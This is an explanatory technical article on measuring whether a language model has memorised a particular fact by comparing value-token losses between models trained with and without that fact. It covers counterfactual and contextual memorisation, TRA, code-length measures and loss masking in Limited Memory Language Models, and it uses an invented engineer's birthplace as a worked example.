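# Measuring whether a language model has memorised a fact by comparing losses between training runs

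## Facts, tokens and loss

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text, and it picks up facts from the books, articles and web pages it is trained on. For example, it can often complete a sentence about a well-known novelist with the right birthplace. The model may have stored this fact from a sentence that stated it, but the answer could also be right because many people are born in that town, because the town appeared earlier in the prompt, or because the birthplace follows from other facts in the training text. One way to tell these cases apart is to train a second model in the same way, but without the learning signal for that fact, and compare the two models' losses, which measure how well each model predicts the words that state the fact.

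### Next-token prediction

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes some text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. More precisely, the model assigns probabilities to tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words, spaces or punctuation marks, depending on the tokeniser, the program that splits the text before the model receives it. Training needs no human labels because the text already contains the right answers. At each position, the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to raise that probability.

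The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log p(actual next token)

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the example sentence "I really like chocolate". The loss on "chocolate" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to it, given the first three words. Averaging this loss over all tokens gives the figure that AI companies publish as log-perplexity, or cross-entropy loss.

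A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.001 gives 6.91. These losses are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give losses in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits, so the last two losses are 1 bit and just under 10 bits. Halving the probability always adds one bit, whether it falls from 0.5 to 0.25 or from 0.002 to 0.001. The loss therefore reflects changes that a count of correct answers would miss. If a model's probability for the correct town rises from 0.001 to 0.1, its loss falls by 4.6 nats, but it would still usually name another town when asked.

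During training, the model always receives the actual preceding tokens from the text, whatever it would have predicted itself. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. It matters for names that span several tokens, because the model receives the actual first token before it has to predict the next one. The loss is calculated without regard to whether the text is true. As Raschka notes, next-token prediction provides no labels for factual correctness, so a false sentence that appears often enough will also end up with a low loss. Below, "fact" means something that a text states, and several of the experiments use facts about invented people and events.

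### Marking the fact in a sentence

A fact here links a subject, a relation and a value. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, write it as an arrow from (entity, relation) to value. Their example is a sentence about Napoleon's birth that gives the date, the place and his mother's name. They count it as common knowledge that he had a mother and was born somewhere at some time, because the same is true of everyone else. The specific date and names don't generalise in this way, so a model can predict them reliably only if it has got them from somewhere.

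Take an invented sentence of the same sort:

Odile Marrenbach, a bridge engineer, was born in **Kecskemét**.

The subject is Odile Marrenbach, the relation is "born in", and the value is Kecskemét, a town in Hungary. A tokeniser might split the town's name into three tokens, "Kec", "skem" and "ét". The loss on these value tokens is the part that bears on the fact. The loss on "was born in" mostly reflects grammar and the conventions of biographies. Averaging over the whole sentence would obscure the loss on the few value tokens by mixing it with the loss on tokens that any competent model predicts well.

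The loss on a fact also depends on word order. In "Kecskemét was the birthplace of Odile Marrenbach", the town comes before anything that identifies the person, so a model could know the fact perfectly and still have a high loss on the town. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes such as birthplace, university and employer. To avoid the word-order problem, they checked by hand that every sentence template put the person's name and the kind of attribute before the value, so that a model with perfect knowledge could reach zero loss on the value. They also inserted names and values only after tokenising the templates, because a tokeniser may otherwise merge "1990" and the full stop after it into one token, whose loss would partly measure punctuation.

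With several value tokens, one has to decide whether to add the losses or average them. Suppose one model trained on the sentence about Marrenbach and another never did, and that they give the three pieces these probabilities (the numbers are made up):

| Value token | Trained on the sentence: probability | Loss (nats) | Never trained on it: probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kec | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
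| skem | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| ét | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Sum | | 0.75 | | 6.97 |
| Average | | 0.25 | | 2.32 |

Almost all of the difference comes from the first token. Few continuations are plausible after "Kec", so completing the name depends more on knowing its spelling than on knowing the person's biography. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the losses add up, and the loss on the whole name is 6.97 nats. The model that never trained on the sentence therefore gives the full name a probability a little below one in a thousand. The average loss per token is 2.32 nats, which is the loss a one-token name would have if its probability were about one in ten. Averaging makes a long name look easier to predict than it is, just because the tokeniser split it into more tokens.

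Per-token averages are standard for whole corpora because they allow comparison between texts of different lengths. For single facts, the sum is better. Zucchet and colleagues sum the loss over the tokens of each value and average only across the six attributes. They do this to make their figure easier to compare with a no-knowledge baseline, which is the loss of a predictor that has the distribution of values but no information about the particular person.

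### Reciting a passage and knowing a fact

"Memorised" can mean two things, and a model can do one without the other. In verbatim memorisation, the model reproduces a training passage word for word. In factual memorisation, it retains the content and can use it in a different wording. Zucchet and colleagues call only the second "knowledge". In their example, remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France" is memorisation, while knowing that Paris is the capital is knowledge.

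Verbatim and factual memorisation are tested differently. In *FICTIONALQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write documents about fictional events, then trained other models on them. To test verbatim memorisation, they gave a model the start of a training document and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens exactly. To test factual memorisation, they asked questions about facts the model had seen only in documents. They also describe stylistic memorisation, where the output resembles a training text in style but not in content. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) finds that some definitions of memorisation rely on matching strings and others on differences in loss. String matching works for recitation, but a fact can be worded in many ways, so a failed match is weak evidence that the model hasn't memorised it.

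A model can reach near-zero loss on a training passage and still have little usable knowledge of what is in it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained some models on structured outlines of fictional events, which were bare lists of people, places and details, instead of the articles and blog posts written from those outlines. These models' loss on the outlines fell to nearly zero, yet they improved least on multiple-choice questions about the events. Repetition may be part of the reason, since there were only about 100 outlines and training cycled through them much faster than through the documents.

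A model may also recall a fact about a person under one name but not under another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked models the same question about the same person under different names. Pythia-12B, an open research model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. In a preliminary test, the model answered 23.7% of such pairs of questions inconsistently. Sometimes it was right under the alternative name and wrong under the usual one. So the loss on "Kecskemét" could be high after one form of Marrenbach's name and low after another.

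### What a low loss leaves open

If a model has a low loss on "Kecskemét", the simplest explanation besides storage is that the town was already in the context. If an earlier paragraph mentions Marrenbach's childhood in Kecskemét, the model only has to copy the name. A closed-book test rules this out by keeping the answer out of the prompt and allowing no retrieval. When memory and context are both available, it is hard to tell which one a model used. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts containing statements that contradicted what the models had learned about world capitals and other facts. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer, but changing only the phrasing of the question could shift a model's reliance on memory by as much as 80 percentage points.

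A model may also predict a value well because the value is common. If Marrenbach had been born in London, a model trained on no text about her could still predict her birthplace fairly well, since London is a frequent birthplace. Jurafsky and Martin give a cruder example, the sentence "The professor said that he". A model trained on many such sentences may give "he" a high probability without information about any particular professor.

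A model may also be able to derive the value from other statements in its training data, even if no sentence states it. If one text says that Marrenbach was born in the same town as her brother, and another says that he was born in Kecskemét, the model can infer her birthplace. Correlations can also help a model predict a value. In the artificial biographies that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li built in 2023, a person's current city was correlated with their employer, so a model could partly predict one from the other. Zucchet and colleagues removed this correlation when they adapted the dataset, so that no fact could be derived from the rest, but nobody can do the same for text from the web.

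### Two models and the gap between them

A single loss mixes all of these sources together. A second model gives something to subtract. Call the model trained to predict the text that states the fact the exposed model, and the one trained by the same recipe with the learning signal for the fact withheld the comparison model. Then, on the value tokens and in the same context,

loss gap = comparison model's loss − exposed model's loss

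The gap is positive when exposure lowered the loss. In the Marrenbach example it is about 6.2 nats, or 9 bits. A difference of logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so this gap means that the exposed model gives the town 500 times the probability that the comparison model does. If both models had given the town a probability of 0.47, both losses would be as low as the exposed model's is now, but the gap would be zero because the fact would be just as easy to predict without exposure to the sentence.

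*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same ordering for whole strings of text. It dates the start of counterfactual memorisation to the first epoch (pass through the training data) at which a string's loss drops below its loss in a model trained on the same data without that string.

The subtraction works because most of the other sources are available to both models. Both receive the same prompt, have learned which towns are common, and can use any related sentences that remain in the training text. They must also use the same tokeniser. Jurafsky and Martin warn that per-token scores are hard to compare between models with very different tokenisers, and the same applies to a loss gap measured on the tokens of a name.

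Studies differ in which of the two models they train in a non-standard way. Zhao and colleagues used loss masking on the comparison model. They kept the value tokens in its input but excluded them from the loss, so the model received the values as context but was never trained to predict them. On a set of invented author profiles, the loss on those tokens fell quickly under the standard objective and stayed high under the masked one, so the two losses diverged early in training. Zhao and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that the masked model did not store the facts in its parameters.

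In studies that insert new facts, by contrast, the exposed model is the altered one. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used fictional events that an ordinary model would not have seen in training. They made exposed models by continuing to train existing ones on a mixture of about 5% fiction and 95% web text, and for comparison they trained a model on the web text alone. Loss on the answers to questions about the fictional events fell only when the mixture included the fiction. The exposed model's loss is still subtracted from the other's. The sign is easy to reverse by mistake if one thinks of the unaltered model as "the original" and measures everything as a change from it.

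A positive gap in such a study can come from more than the individual facts. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues held out some events entirely, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose almost as much for those events as for the events in training. The models had evidently learned from the fictional documents what answers in this invented world tend to look like, although some overlap between the events may also have contributed. The web-text model had learned neither these patterns nor the facts. A comparison model trained on the same fiction with a single fact withheld would have come much closer to isolating the effect of that fact.

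## Memorisation as a difference between two trained models

The definition of memorisation as a difference between trained models comes from work on image classifiers, programs that assign labels such as "bus" or "heron" to pictures. If a training set wrongly labels a photograph of a heron as a bus, nothing in the other pictures points to that label. A classifier that outputs "bus" for this photograph has probably stored the label. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this idea into a formula:

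memorisation of an example = P(recorded label, training with the example) − P(recorded label, training without it)

These probabilities are taken over the random parts of training, such as the starting values of the parameters, so the score describes a training procedure and a dataset rather than a single trained model. If 95 of 100 classifiers trained with the photograph label it "bus", and 10 of 100 trained without it do, the score is 0.85. Feldman suggests counting a label as memorised when the score exceeds a fixed value such as 0.5. A score near zero can mean that the other pictures were enough to predict the label, or that the classifier failed to learn it even with the photograph in training.

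### Scoring every example with the same set of models

Applying the formula directly takes a very large number of training runs. Feldman and Zhang (2020) calculated in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that estimating one example's score with a standard deviation of σ takes about 1/σ² training runs without that example. Scoring every example in a dataset of n examples therefore takes about n/σ² runs, which is 5 million for 50,000 images and a standard deviation of 0.1.

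Their solution was to train each model on a random subset of the data. Each image is in some subsets and not others, so one can take the difference between the average result of the models trained with it and the average result of those trained without it. The same models can be regrouped for every other image, so the total number of runs is about 1/σ², however large the dataset.

Feldman and Zhang trained 4,000 models on the image dataset CIFAR-100 and 2,000 on the larger ImageNet, each on a subset containing 70% of the training images. With 4,000 models, about 2,800 are trained on any particular image and 1,200 are not. By their error bound, the typical error of a score is then at most about 0.035. About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or higher.

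The subset method measures a slightly different quantity. Feldman's original formula compares models trained on the full dataset with models trained on the full dataset minus one example, while the subset version averages the effect of adding the example to many smaller datasets. Larger subsets make the two quantities more similar but leave fewer models trained without the example.

Feldman and Zhang also tried a method that needed less computation on CIFAR-100. They trained one network on all the images, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on each subset. This method completely failed to detect memorised images. They concluded that most memorisation happens in the deeper layers, which in this setup had already trained on every image. Measuring a loss gap runs into the same problem if the comparison model starts from a checkpoint already trained on the fact,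 because the comparison needs a model that was never trained on it.

### Counterfactual memorisation in language models

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried the definition over to text. For a document x,

mem(x) = E[ M(A(S), x) | x in S ] − E[ M(A(S), x) | x not in S ]

Here S is a random subset of the training documents, A(S) is the model trained on S, and M measures how well that model predicts the document x. E is the average over random subsets and over the randomness of training. The first term averages over models trained on x and the second over models trained without it, so a positive score means that training on x helped the model predict it.

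The researchers used three collections, one each of web pages, news articles and Wikipedia articles, and took about 2.1 million documents from each. For each collection they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents, so any given document was in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from that of the other 300. They needed many models because the random variation between two training runs obscures the effect of a single document. Separate sets of models began to agree closely on the ranking of documents once each set had about 96 models.

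The highest-scoring documents were mostly unusual in form, such as tables, lists, multilingual pages and text in capitals. One news report written entirely in capitals scored 0.65. Reports of specific events tended to score in the middle, and a templated notice about stock options scored 0.036. The hardest documents also scored low, because even models trained on them predicted them badly. Text that appears in many other documents scores low by design, since leaving out one copy changes little.

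Zhang and colleagues measured performance by token accuracy, which is how often the model's most likely next token is the right one, given the actual preceding text. Token accuracy is easy to interpret for a long document but coarse for a single fact. It misses a large fall in loss if another token stays more likely, and it can exaggerate a tiny one. Suppose that training on the sentence about Odile Marrenbach moves the probability of "Kec" only from 0.49 to 0.51, and that of "Buda", the start of Budapest, from 0.51 to 0.49. Accuracy on the token jumps from 0 to 1, although the loss falls by only 0.04 nats. Averaging over a document also dilutes the fact, because correcting one token in a 300-token document raises accuracy by only a third of a percentage point.

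To use loss instead, M can be defined as the negative of the loss on the value tokens. The formula then gives the average loss of the models trained without the document minus the average loss of the models trained with it, which is the loss gap averaged over many training runs.

Unlike accuracy, loss has no upper limit, so a few comparison models with very high losses can dominate the average. If one comparison model gives the town a probability of 0.1 and another gives it 0.00001, their average loss is 6.9 nats, the same as if both had given it 0.001. The average of the two probabilities is about 0.05, which corresponds to a loss of only 3.0 nats. A reported gap therefore depends on whether one averages the losses or the probabilities.

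### Comparing with the lowest loss at any epoch

When models train on the same data many times, the result can depend on when the comparison model's loss is measured. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* shows that when a model trains repeatedly without a certain string, its loss on that string first falls, as it learns the language from the other strings, and later rises, as it starts to memorise them. The counterfactual score compares the two models at the same epoch, so part of a gap late in training may come from the comparison model getting worse.

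Contextual memorisation, the measure that the paper proposes, removes this part. It compares the exposed model with the lowest loss that the comparison model reached at any epoch:

contextual score = (lowest comparison loss − exposed loss) / lowest comparison loss

The score is zero until the exposed model's loss drops below that lowest value, so a string counts as memorised only when the model predicts it better than it ever could from the rest of the language. The researchers illustrate this with an English speaker and a German speaker who each learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway, so less of their recital depends on memory.

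The counterfactual score in the same paper has the same form, but uses the comparison loss at the current epoch in both places. The contextual score can never be larger than the counterfactual score. Each score equals 1 minus the ratio of the exposed loss to a comparison loss, and the contextual score uses the lowest comparison loss, which can't be above the current one. Dividing by it gives an equal or larger ratio, and so an equal or smaller score. Contextual memorisation therefore can't begin at an earlier epoch than counterfactual memorisation.

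Suppose the comparison model's loss on "Kecskemét" falls to 5.0 nats at the third epoch and climbs to 6.97 by the tenth, when the exposed model's loss is 0.75. At the tenth epoch, the counterfactual score is 0.89 and the contextual score is 0.85. The difference is larger in nats, with a gap of 6.2 for the counterfactual score and 4.2 for the contextual score. If the exposed model's loss were 5.5 at some epoch and the comparison model's were 6.0, the counterfactual score would be positive and the contextual score would be zero. If the comparison loss were still falling when training ended, as one would often expect in a run that passes over its data only once, the two final scores would be the same.

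Dividing by the comparison loss can give the same score to very different changes in probability. A fall from 7.0 to 0.7 nats and a fall from 0.70 to 0.07 both score 0.9, but the first raises the probability of the value from about one in a thousand to one in two, and the second from one in two to 93%. For a single fact, the raw gap in nats or bits is more informative because it distinguishes these cases.

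The choice of measure changed the paper's conclusions about the same training runs. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on strings from artificial languages with grammars they had written. At the epoch with the lowest loss on unseen strings, they compared ways of deciding which strings were memorised. When they counted a string as memorised if its loss was below 0.2, they found no memorised strings in a language with very varied strings and almost all strings memorised in a more repetitive one. Using counterfactual and contextual scores, they found nearly all strings memorised in the varied language and a sizeable share in the repetitive one. A low loss was easier to reach in the repetitive language, with or without memorising.

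Measuring contextual memorisation still requires a separate training run for each string. To avoid that, the researchers substituted the loss on an unseen string of similar frequency, and found that the error was small in their artificial languages. This substitution would be riskier for facts, because one birthplace can be much easier to guess than another that appears equally often in the training text.

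### One model on each half of the data

Hundreds of models are too many for most purposes. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, get by with two. They split a set of documents at random into equal halves and train one model on each half, with the same architecture and the same procedure. For a document in the first half, the Target Reference Advantage (TRA) at each token is

TRA = log p(token | target model) − log p(token | reference model)

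The target model is trained on the half of the data that contains the document, and the reference model is trained on the other half. A log-probability is a negative loss, so TRA is the reference model's loss minus the target model's loss. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues average this difference over the tokens of interest, such as those of a name or phone number. In the Marrenbach example, a total gap of 6.2 nats over three tokens gives a TRA of about 2.1 nats per token.

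The average of TRA over many random splits and training runs equals the counterfactual score in its loss form, with each subset holding half the data. A single pair of models therefore gives an unbiased estimate of that score, but a noisy one, because the result depends on one random split and two training runs.

TRA equals the generalisation gap when averaged over random documents from the target model's half, counting every token that training covers. The generalisation gap is a model's loss on unseen text minus its loss on its training text. The reference model has never trained on these documents, so its average loss on them is its loss on unseen text. The target model has the same loss on unseen text, on average, because both models come from the same procedure and the same kind of data. Subtracting the target model's loss on these documents, which it did train on, therefore gives the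 generalisation gap.

Feldman had already shown the equivalent for labels: the average memorisation score equals the expected error on new examples minus the expected error on training examples. (His lemma prints the two errors in the opposite order, which would reverse the sign.)

An average loss can hide the memorisation of a few facts, though. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 2,000 invented files about job applicants. For most files, the model had to give details that were stated in the file. In one version, 1% of the files instead required the applicant's favourite number, a random four-digit number that appeared nowhere in the file, so the model could only predict it by memorising it. The researchers stopped training when the loss on held-out files was lowest, which is the usual precaution against overfitting, but the model had still memorised the 20 numbers almost perfectly.

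The model memorised the secret numbers because the ordinary files kept the held-out loss falling for several more epochs, and each epoch was another pass over the numbers. When the researchers trained on the favourite-number files alone, the held-out loss was lowest after one epoch, and the model memorised the numbers much less. A small generalisation gap over a whole dataset is therefore weak evidence about whether the model has memorised any one fact in it, and the gap on a fact depends partly on what else is in the training data.

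### Memorisation as saved code length

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) start from compression in *How much do language models memorize?*. Arithmetic coding can use a language model to compress text, with shorter codes for text to which the model assigns higher probability. A text with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is its loss in bits. If a trained model encodes a text in fewer bits than a good general model does, the trained model must contain information about that text.

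They call this saving unintended memorisation:

unintended memorisation = code length with the reference model − code length with both models available

With both models available, the encoder uses whichever gives the text the higher probability. The saving in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, or zero if the reference model's probability is higher. The reference model is meant to capture how texts of this kind arise in general, and Morris and colleagues count what it can predict as generalisation. In their example, a model asked for 2 to the power of 100 may give the 31-digit answer because it has stored the number or because it can do the arithmetic. If the reference model can also work out the answer, storing it saves no bits.

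The cut-off at zero biases an average over many facts upwards. If neither model has trained on the facts, their losses differ only by chance, and the positive and negative gaps roughly cancel in a plain average. With the negative gaps set to zero, the average is positive even though neither model has memorised the facts.

To estimate capacity, Morris and colleagues ruled out generalisation by training small models with the GPT-2 architecture on random data. Each sequence had 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries 11 bits and a sequence 704, with no pattern to help predict it. The reference is the exact random distribution, so any drop in code length below 704 bits must come from memorisation.

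As the number of training sequences increased, the total amount stored rose until it reached a ceiling. The ceiling was proportional to model size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the numerical precision of the parameters from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the best way to store the data. They also come from random sequences and models of up to about 20 million parameters, so they don't translate directly into a number of facts. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the 9 bits saved on Marrenbach's birthplace would use the capacity of two or three parameters, but this is an average over the whole model and doesn't mean that any particular parameters hold the fact.

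On real text, the reference has to be another model. Morris and colleagues used models trained on much more text, including the smaller model's training text. The counterfactual definition instead requires a comparison model that was not trained on the text being tested. Morris and colleagues describe counterfactual memorisation as a case of their own definition with a different reference model. That is right about the basic comparison, but Zhang and colleagues also average over many models, use accuracy instead of code length and keep negative scores.

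### One fact against different references

In loss form, all of these measures compare the same two quantities:

log ratio = log p(value tokens | trained model) − log p(value tokens | reference)

The measures differ in their reference and in details such as averaging over tokens, dividing by the reference loss or cutting off at zero. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues show that many older measures fit the same pattern. Even a plain loss threshold fits it if the reference is a uniform guess over the vocabulary.

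To see how much the reference matters, suppose someone fine-tunes a model on short biographies, one of which states that Odile Marrenbach was born in Kecskemét. The fine-tuned model's total loss on the three tokens of the town's name is 0.75 nats. The reference losses below are made up but plausible.

| Reference | Reference loss (nats) | Log ratio (nats) | Score in the form its definition uses |
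|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess over 50,000 tokens | 32.5 | 31.7 | Plain loss: 0.25 nats per token |
| The same model before fine-tuning | 9.3 | 8.5 | Log ratio: 2.8 nats per token |
| Model trained without the sentence, same epoch | 7.0 | 6.2 | Counterfactual: 0.89 of the reference loss |
| Model trained without the sentence, best epoch | 5.0 | 4.2 | Contextual: 0.85 of the reference loss |
| Model trained on the other half of the biographies | 7.0 | 6.2 | TRA: 2.1 nats per token |
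| Larger model trained on more text, including the sentence | 0.5 | −0.2 | Unintended memorisation: 0 bits |

Measuring token accuracy on the three value tokens would give a counterfactual score of 0.33, because the comparison model also predicts "skem" and "ét" correctly when given "Kec".

Every row uses the same fine-tuned model, which assigns the town the same probability. The score against a uniform guess includes the model's ability to spell Kecskemét and to predict a place name after "born in". The score against the model before fine-tuning still includes what the fine-tuned model learned from the other biographies, such as that most of these people are Hungarian. Comparing against a model trained on those other biographies removes that part as well, so this score is closest to the effect of the sentence itself. The last score is zero because the larger model has also learned the birthplace,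 even though the fine-tuned model can state it. That zero is correct under Morris and colleagues' definition, but it isn't evidence that the fine-tuned model never stored the birthplace.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared several reference models for TRAP, their training method meant to stop a model from memorising private details while it learns a task. TRAP adds a penalty whenever the target model gives a token much more probability than the reference model does. They tested it on student essays containing names, email addresses and phone numbers. The best reference was an ordinary model trained on the half of the essays not used to train the target model. The worst was the original model from before fine-tuning, because the penalty then applied to everything the target model had learned from the essays, useful or not. With that reference, the target model got worse at predicting essays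 and still memorised nearly as much as it did without the penalty.

They also trained two models together, each serving as the other's reference. At 1 billion parameters, the larger of the two sizes they tried, this reduced memorisation no more than training without the penalty. The two models could raise the same probabilities together, which closed the gap between them without removing what they had memorised. A small loss gap is therefore weak evidence against memorisation unless the comparison model lacked the fact.

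Even the best reference model in the table is trained without a whole text, which usually contains more than one fact. If Marrenbach's biography also says that she went to school in Kecskemét, leaving it out removes both statements from the training data. Some of the 6.2 nats may then come from the statement about her school rather than the one about her birth.

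## Withholding the learning signal for factual tokens

Researchers can withhold a few tokens in one sentence, or every statement of a fact across the training data, rather than a whole text. Each choice produces a different comparison model, so the loss gap measures something different each time.

### Deleting, masking and replacing

Deleting a document that gives Odile Marrenbach's birthplace may leave that fact on other pages, and it also removes the document's other facts. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) trained a classifier to label individual tokens of web text as medical or not, with the aim of keeping medical knowledge out of language models. The labels showed that documents often mix medical and non-medical text. Only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens, and only about half of the tokens were medical in documents that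 a separate classifier labelled as medical overall.

Deleting every statement of the fact solves the problem of other copies. This is easy with invented data. TOFU, the set of author profiles that Zhao and colleagues used, has 200 invented authors with 20 questions and answers each, and one of its standard reference models trains on everything except the material about 5% of the authors. It is harder with web text, where researchers would have to find every sentence that gives the birthplace, in any wording. Deleting sentences also shifts all later text, so the two models stop receiving the same batches at the same steps unless the researchers fill the gaps.

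Loss masking leaves the text as it is and changes only which tokens count towards the loss:

loss = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | all tokens before xₜ)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 0 for the value tokens of the withheld fact and 1 for all other tokens. In the sentence about Marrenbach, mₜ is 0 for "Kec", "skem" and "ét", so no training step raises the probability of the town's name at that point. Both runs can use the same batches in the same order. The only side effect is that if the training program averages the loss over the unmasked tokens, each of them gets slightly more weight. With 256 texts of 1,024 tokens in a batch, masking three tokens increases that weight by about one part in 87,000.

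The last option, which Rathi and Radford call removal, is to replace the value tokens with a placeholder and also mask the loss at those positions. In the sentence about Marrenbach's birthplace, the placeholder replaces the town's name, so the model never receives the name there, but the rest of the text may make less sense without it.

| Change | What the comparison model still receives | What the gap measures |
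|---|---|---|
| Delete one document | Any other documents that state the fact | What this document added, including its other facts |
| Delete every statement | All text that doesn't state the fact | What all the statements taught, along with anything else in the deleted text |
| Mask the loss on the value tokens | The full text, with the value as context | The effect of training the model to predict the value |
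| Replace the value tokens | The text with a placeholder for the value | The effect of training to predict the value and of having it as context |

The last two rows assume that the change covers every statement of the fact. If it covers only one, the comparison model can still learn the value from the others, just as it can when only one document is deleted.

### Marking facts in billions of tokens

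Masking values across a whole corpus requires a program that can locate them. The best-developed method for this comes from Zhao and colleagues' work on Limited Memory Language Models (LMLMs), which look facts up in a database instead of storing them in their parameters. The models were first called Large Memory Language Models in May 2025, then renamed in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026). LMLMs are meant to be small models whose facts people can edit or delete, but the training method also withholds the learning signal for facts.

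The researchers first had GPT-4o mark the facts in a small sample of passages, giving the subject, relation and value of each. GPT-4o could read the whole passage, so some of its annotations relied on later text that a model predicting from left to right wouldn't have seen. To find these and other bad annotations, the researchers briefly fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on GPT-4o's output. They discarded the annotations whose subject or relation had a loss in the top 10%. They then trained another copy of the smaller model on the cleaned sample and used it to annotate about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which gave a database of 54.6 million facts.

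Each annotation becomes a lookup call in the training text, placed just before the value. With the special marker tokens written as ordinary punctuation, the sentence about Marrenbach would become:

Odile Marrenbach, a bridge engineer, was born in (Odile Marrenbach, birthplace → Kecskemét) Kecskemét.

The town now appears twice, first as the returned value, which stands for the database's answer, and then in the original sentence. Zhao and colleagues mask the loss on the returned value and on the marker that closes the call. They keep the loss on the subject and relation inside the call, because the model has to learn to write the query.

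They also keep the loss on the second "Kecskemét", so the model does train to predict the town there. Once the model has learned to copy returned values, its loss on the second occurrence is small because the town's name is only a few tokens back, so there is little training pressure to store the fact. Until then, the second occurrence may teach the model something about Marrenbach.

When the trained model generates text, it writes the query itself, a program inserts the database's answer, and the model carries on from there.

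### The loss curve on invented authors

Zhao and colleagues observed the diverging losses for invented authors when they fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on TOFU. The model's earlier training data didn't include these authors. They trained for five epochs and measured the loss on the returned values every 125 steps, or about once per epoch. The two objectives gave about the same loss on other kinds of tokens, including the subjects and relations in the lookup calls. This is good evidence that the mask affected the values specifically, rather than making the model worse at everything.

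The published settings don't make clear how closely the two runs match. The standard fine-tuning run listed in the paper used plain TOFU text and a learning rate of 0.00001. The masked run used annotated text and a learning rate five times higher, after a warm-up stage on annotated Wikipedia articles. If the curves come from these two runs, the mask isn't the only difference between them. The standard curve may instead come from a run on annotated text, since the similar losses on subjects and relations would be surprising if the standard model had never trained on lookup calls.

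The curve is also an average over all the facts. An average gap of 5 nats could mean that every fact has a gap of 5, or that 80% of the facts have a gap of 6.25 and the rest have none. So the curve can't show whether the model stored a particular author's birthplace.

A per-fact version would record the loss on each value separately, giving both models the same preceding text. Both runs would start from the same parameters and use the same random seed, data order and learning rate, so that the mask was the only deliberate difference. The masked run would mask only the fact in question, or a small share of the facts, whereas the TOFU run masked them all.

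Zhao and colleagues computed a difference in loss for each fact in Wikipedia, but for another purpose. They trained a standard model and an LMLM for one epoch, then subtracted the LMLM's loss on the five tokens after each lookup call from the standard model's loss on the corresponding tokens of the plain text. The difference was above 1.25 nats per token for half of the facts and above 3.51 for a tenth.

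This difference resembles a loss gap but measures nearly the opposite. The LMLM has just received the answer from the lookup, so its loss is low whether or not it has stored the fact, and the difference is large when the standard model has failed to learn it. If the standard model had memorised Marrenbach's birthplace perfectly, the difference would be near zero, but the loss gap would be large. The researchers used the measure to decide which facts most needed to be in the database, and it suits that purpose well.

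### Masking the value in its original place

A later version of the method, *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), removes the duplicate by putting one marker before the value in the original sentence and another after it, without writing out a query. (This is Yair Feldman, not the Feldman who defined memorisation for image labels.) When the model produces the opening marker, a program takes the model's internal state at that point, a long list of numbers, and searches the database for the entry whose stored list is most similar.

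The training objective has two parts:

loss = −Σ log p(xₜ | all tokens before xₜ) + 0.25 × contrastive loss

The sum leaves out every position after an opening marker, up to and including the closing marker. It includes the opening marker because the model has to learn when to look something up. The contrastive loss trains the search. Each value comes with a question it answers, such as "Where was Odile Marrenbach born?" Training makes the model's internal state at the opening marker more similar to its state at the end of that question, and less similar to its states for other questions in the batch. The annotation guidelines keep answers out of the questions, so this loss doesn't directly train the model to predict the town.

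This arrangement is simpler for measuring a loss gap than the original LMLM's. The value appears once, in its normal place, with only one marker between it and the words that would precede it in plain text. A model trained this way still isn't matched to an ordinary one, because its training adds the markers and another objective. Feldman and colleagues gave their standard models the same architecture and, apart from the contrastive loss, the same training settings, but they were comparing two kinds of model rather than isolating the effect of the mask.

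### What a model can learn from a masked value

A masked value is still part of the input, and the model trains on everything after it. Suppose Marrenbach's biography continues with "She left Hungary at the age of nine". The loss on "Hungary" still counts, and the model can lower it by using the masked town name, "Kecskemét", as a clue. Training therefore changes how the model processes that name in a text about Marrenbach, even though it never trains the model to produce the name there. Rathi and Radford warn that masking may leave a model with "non-trivial contextual representations" of the masked tokens for this reason.

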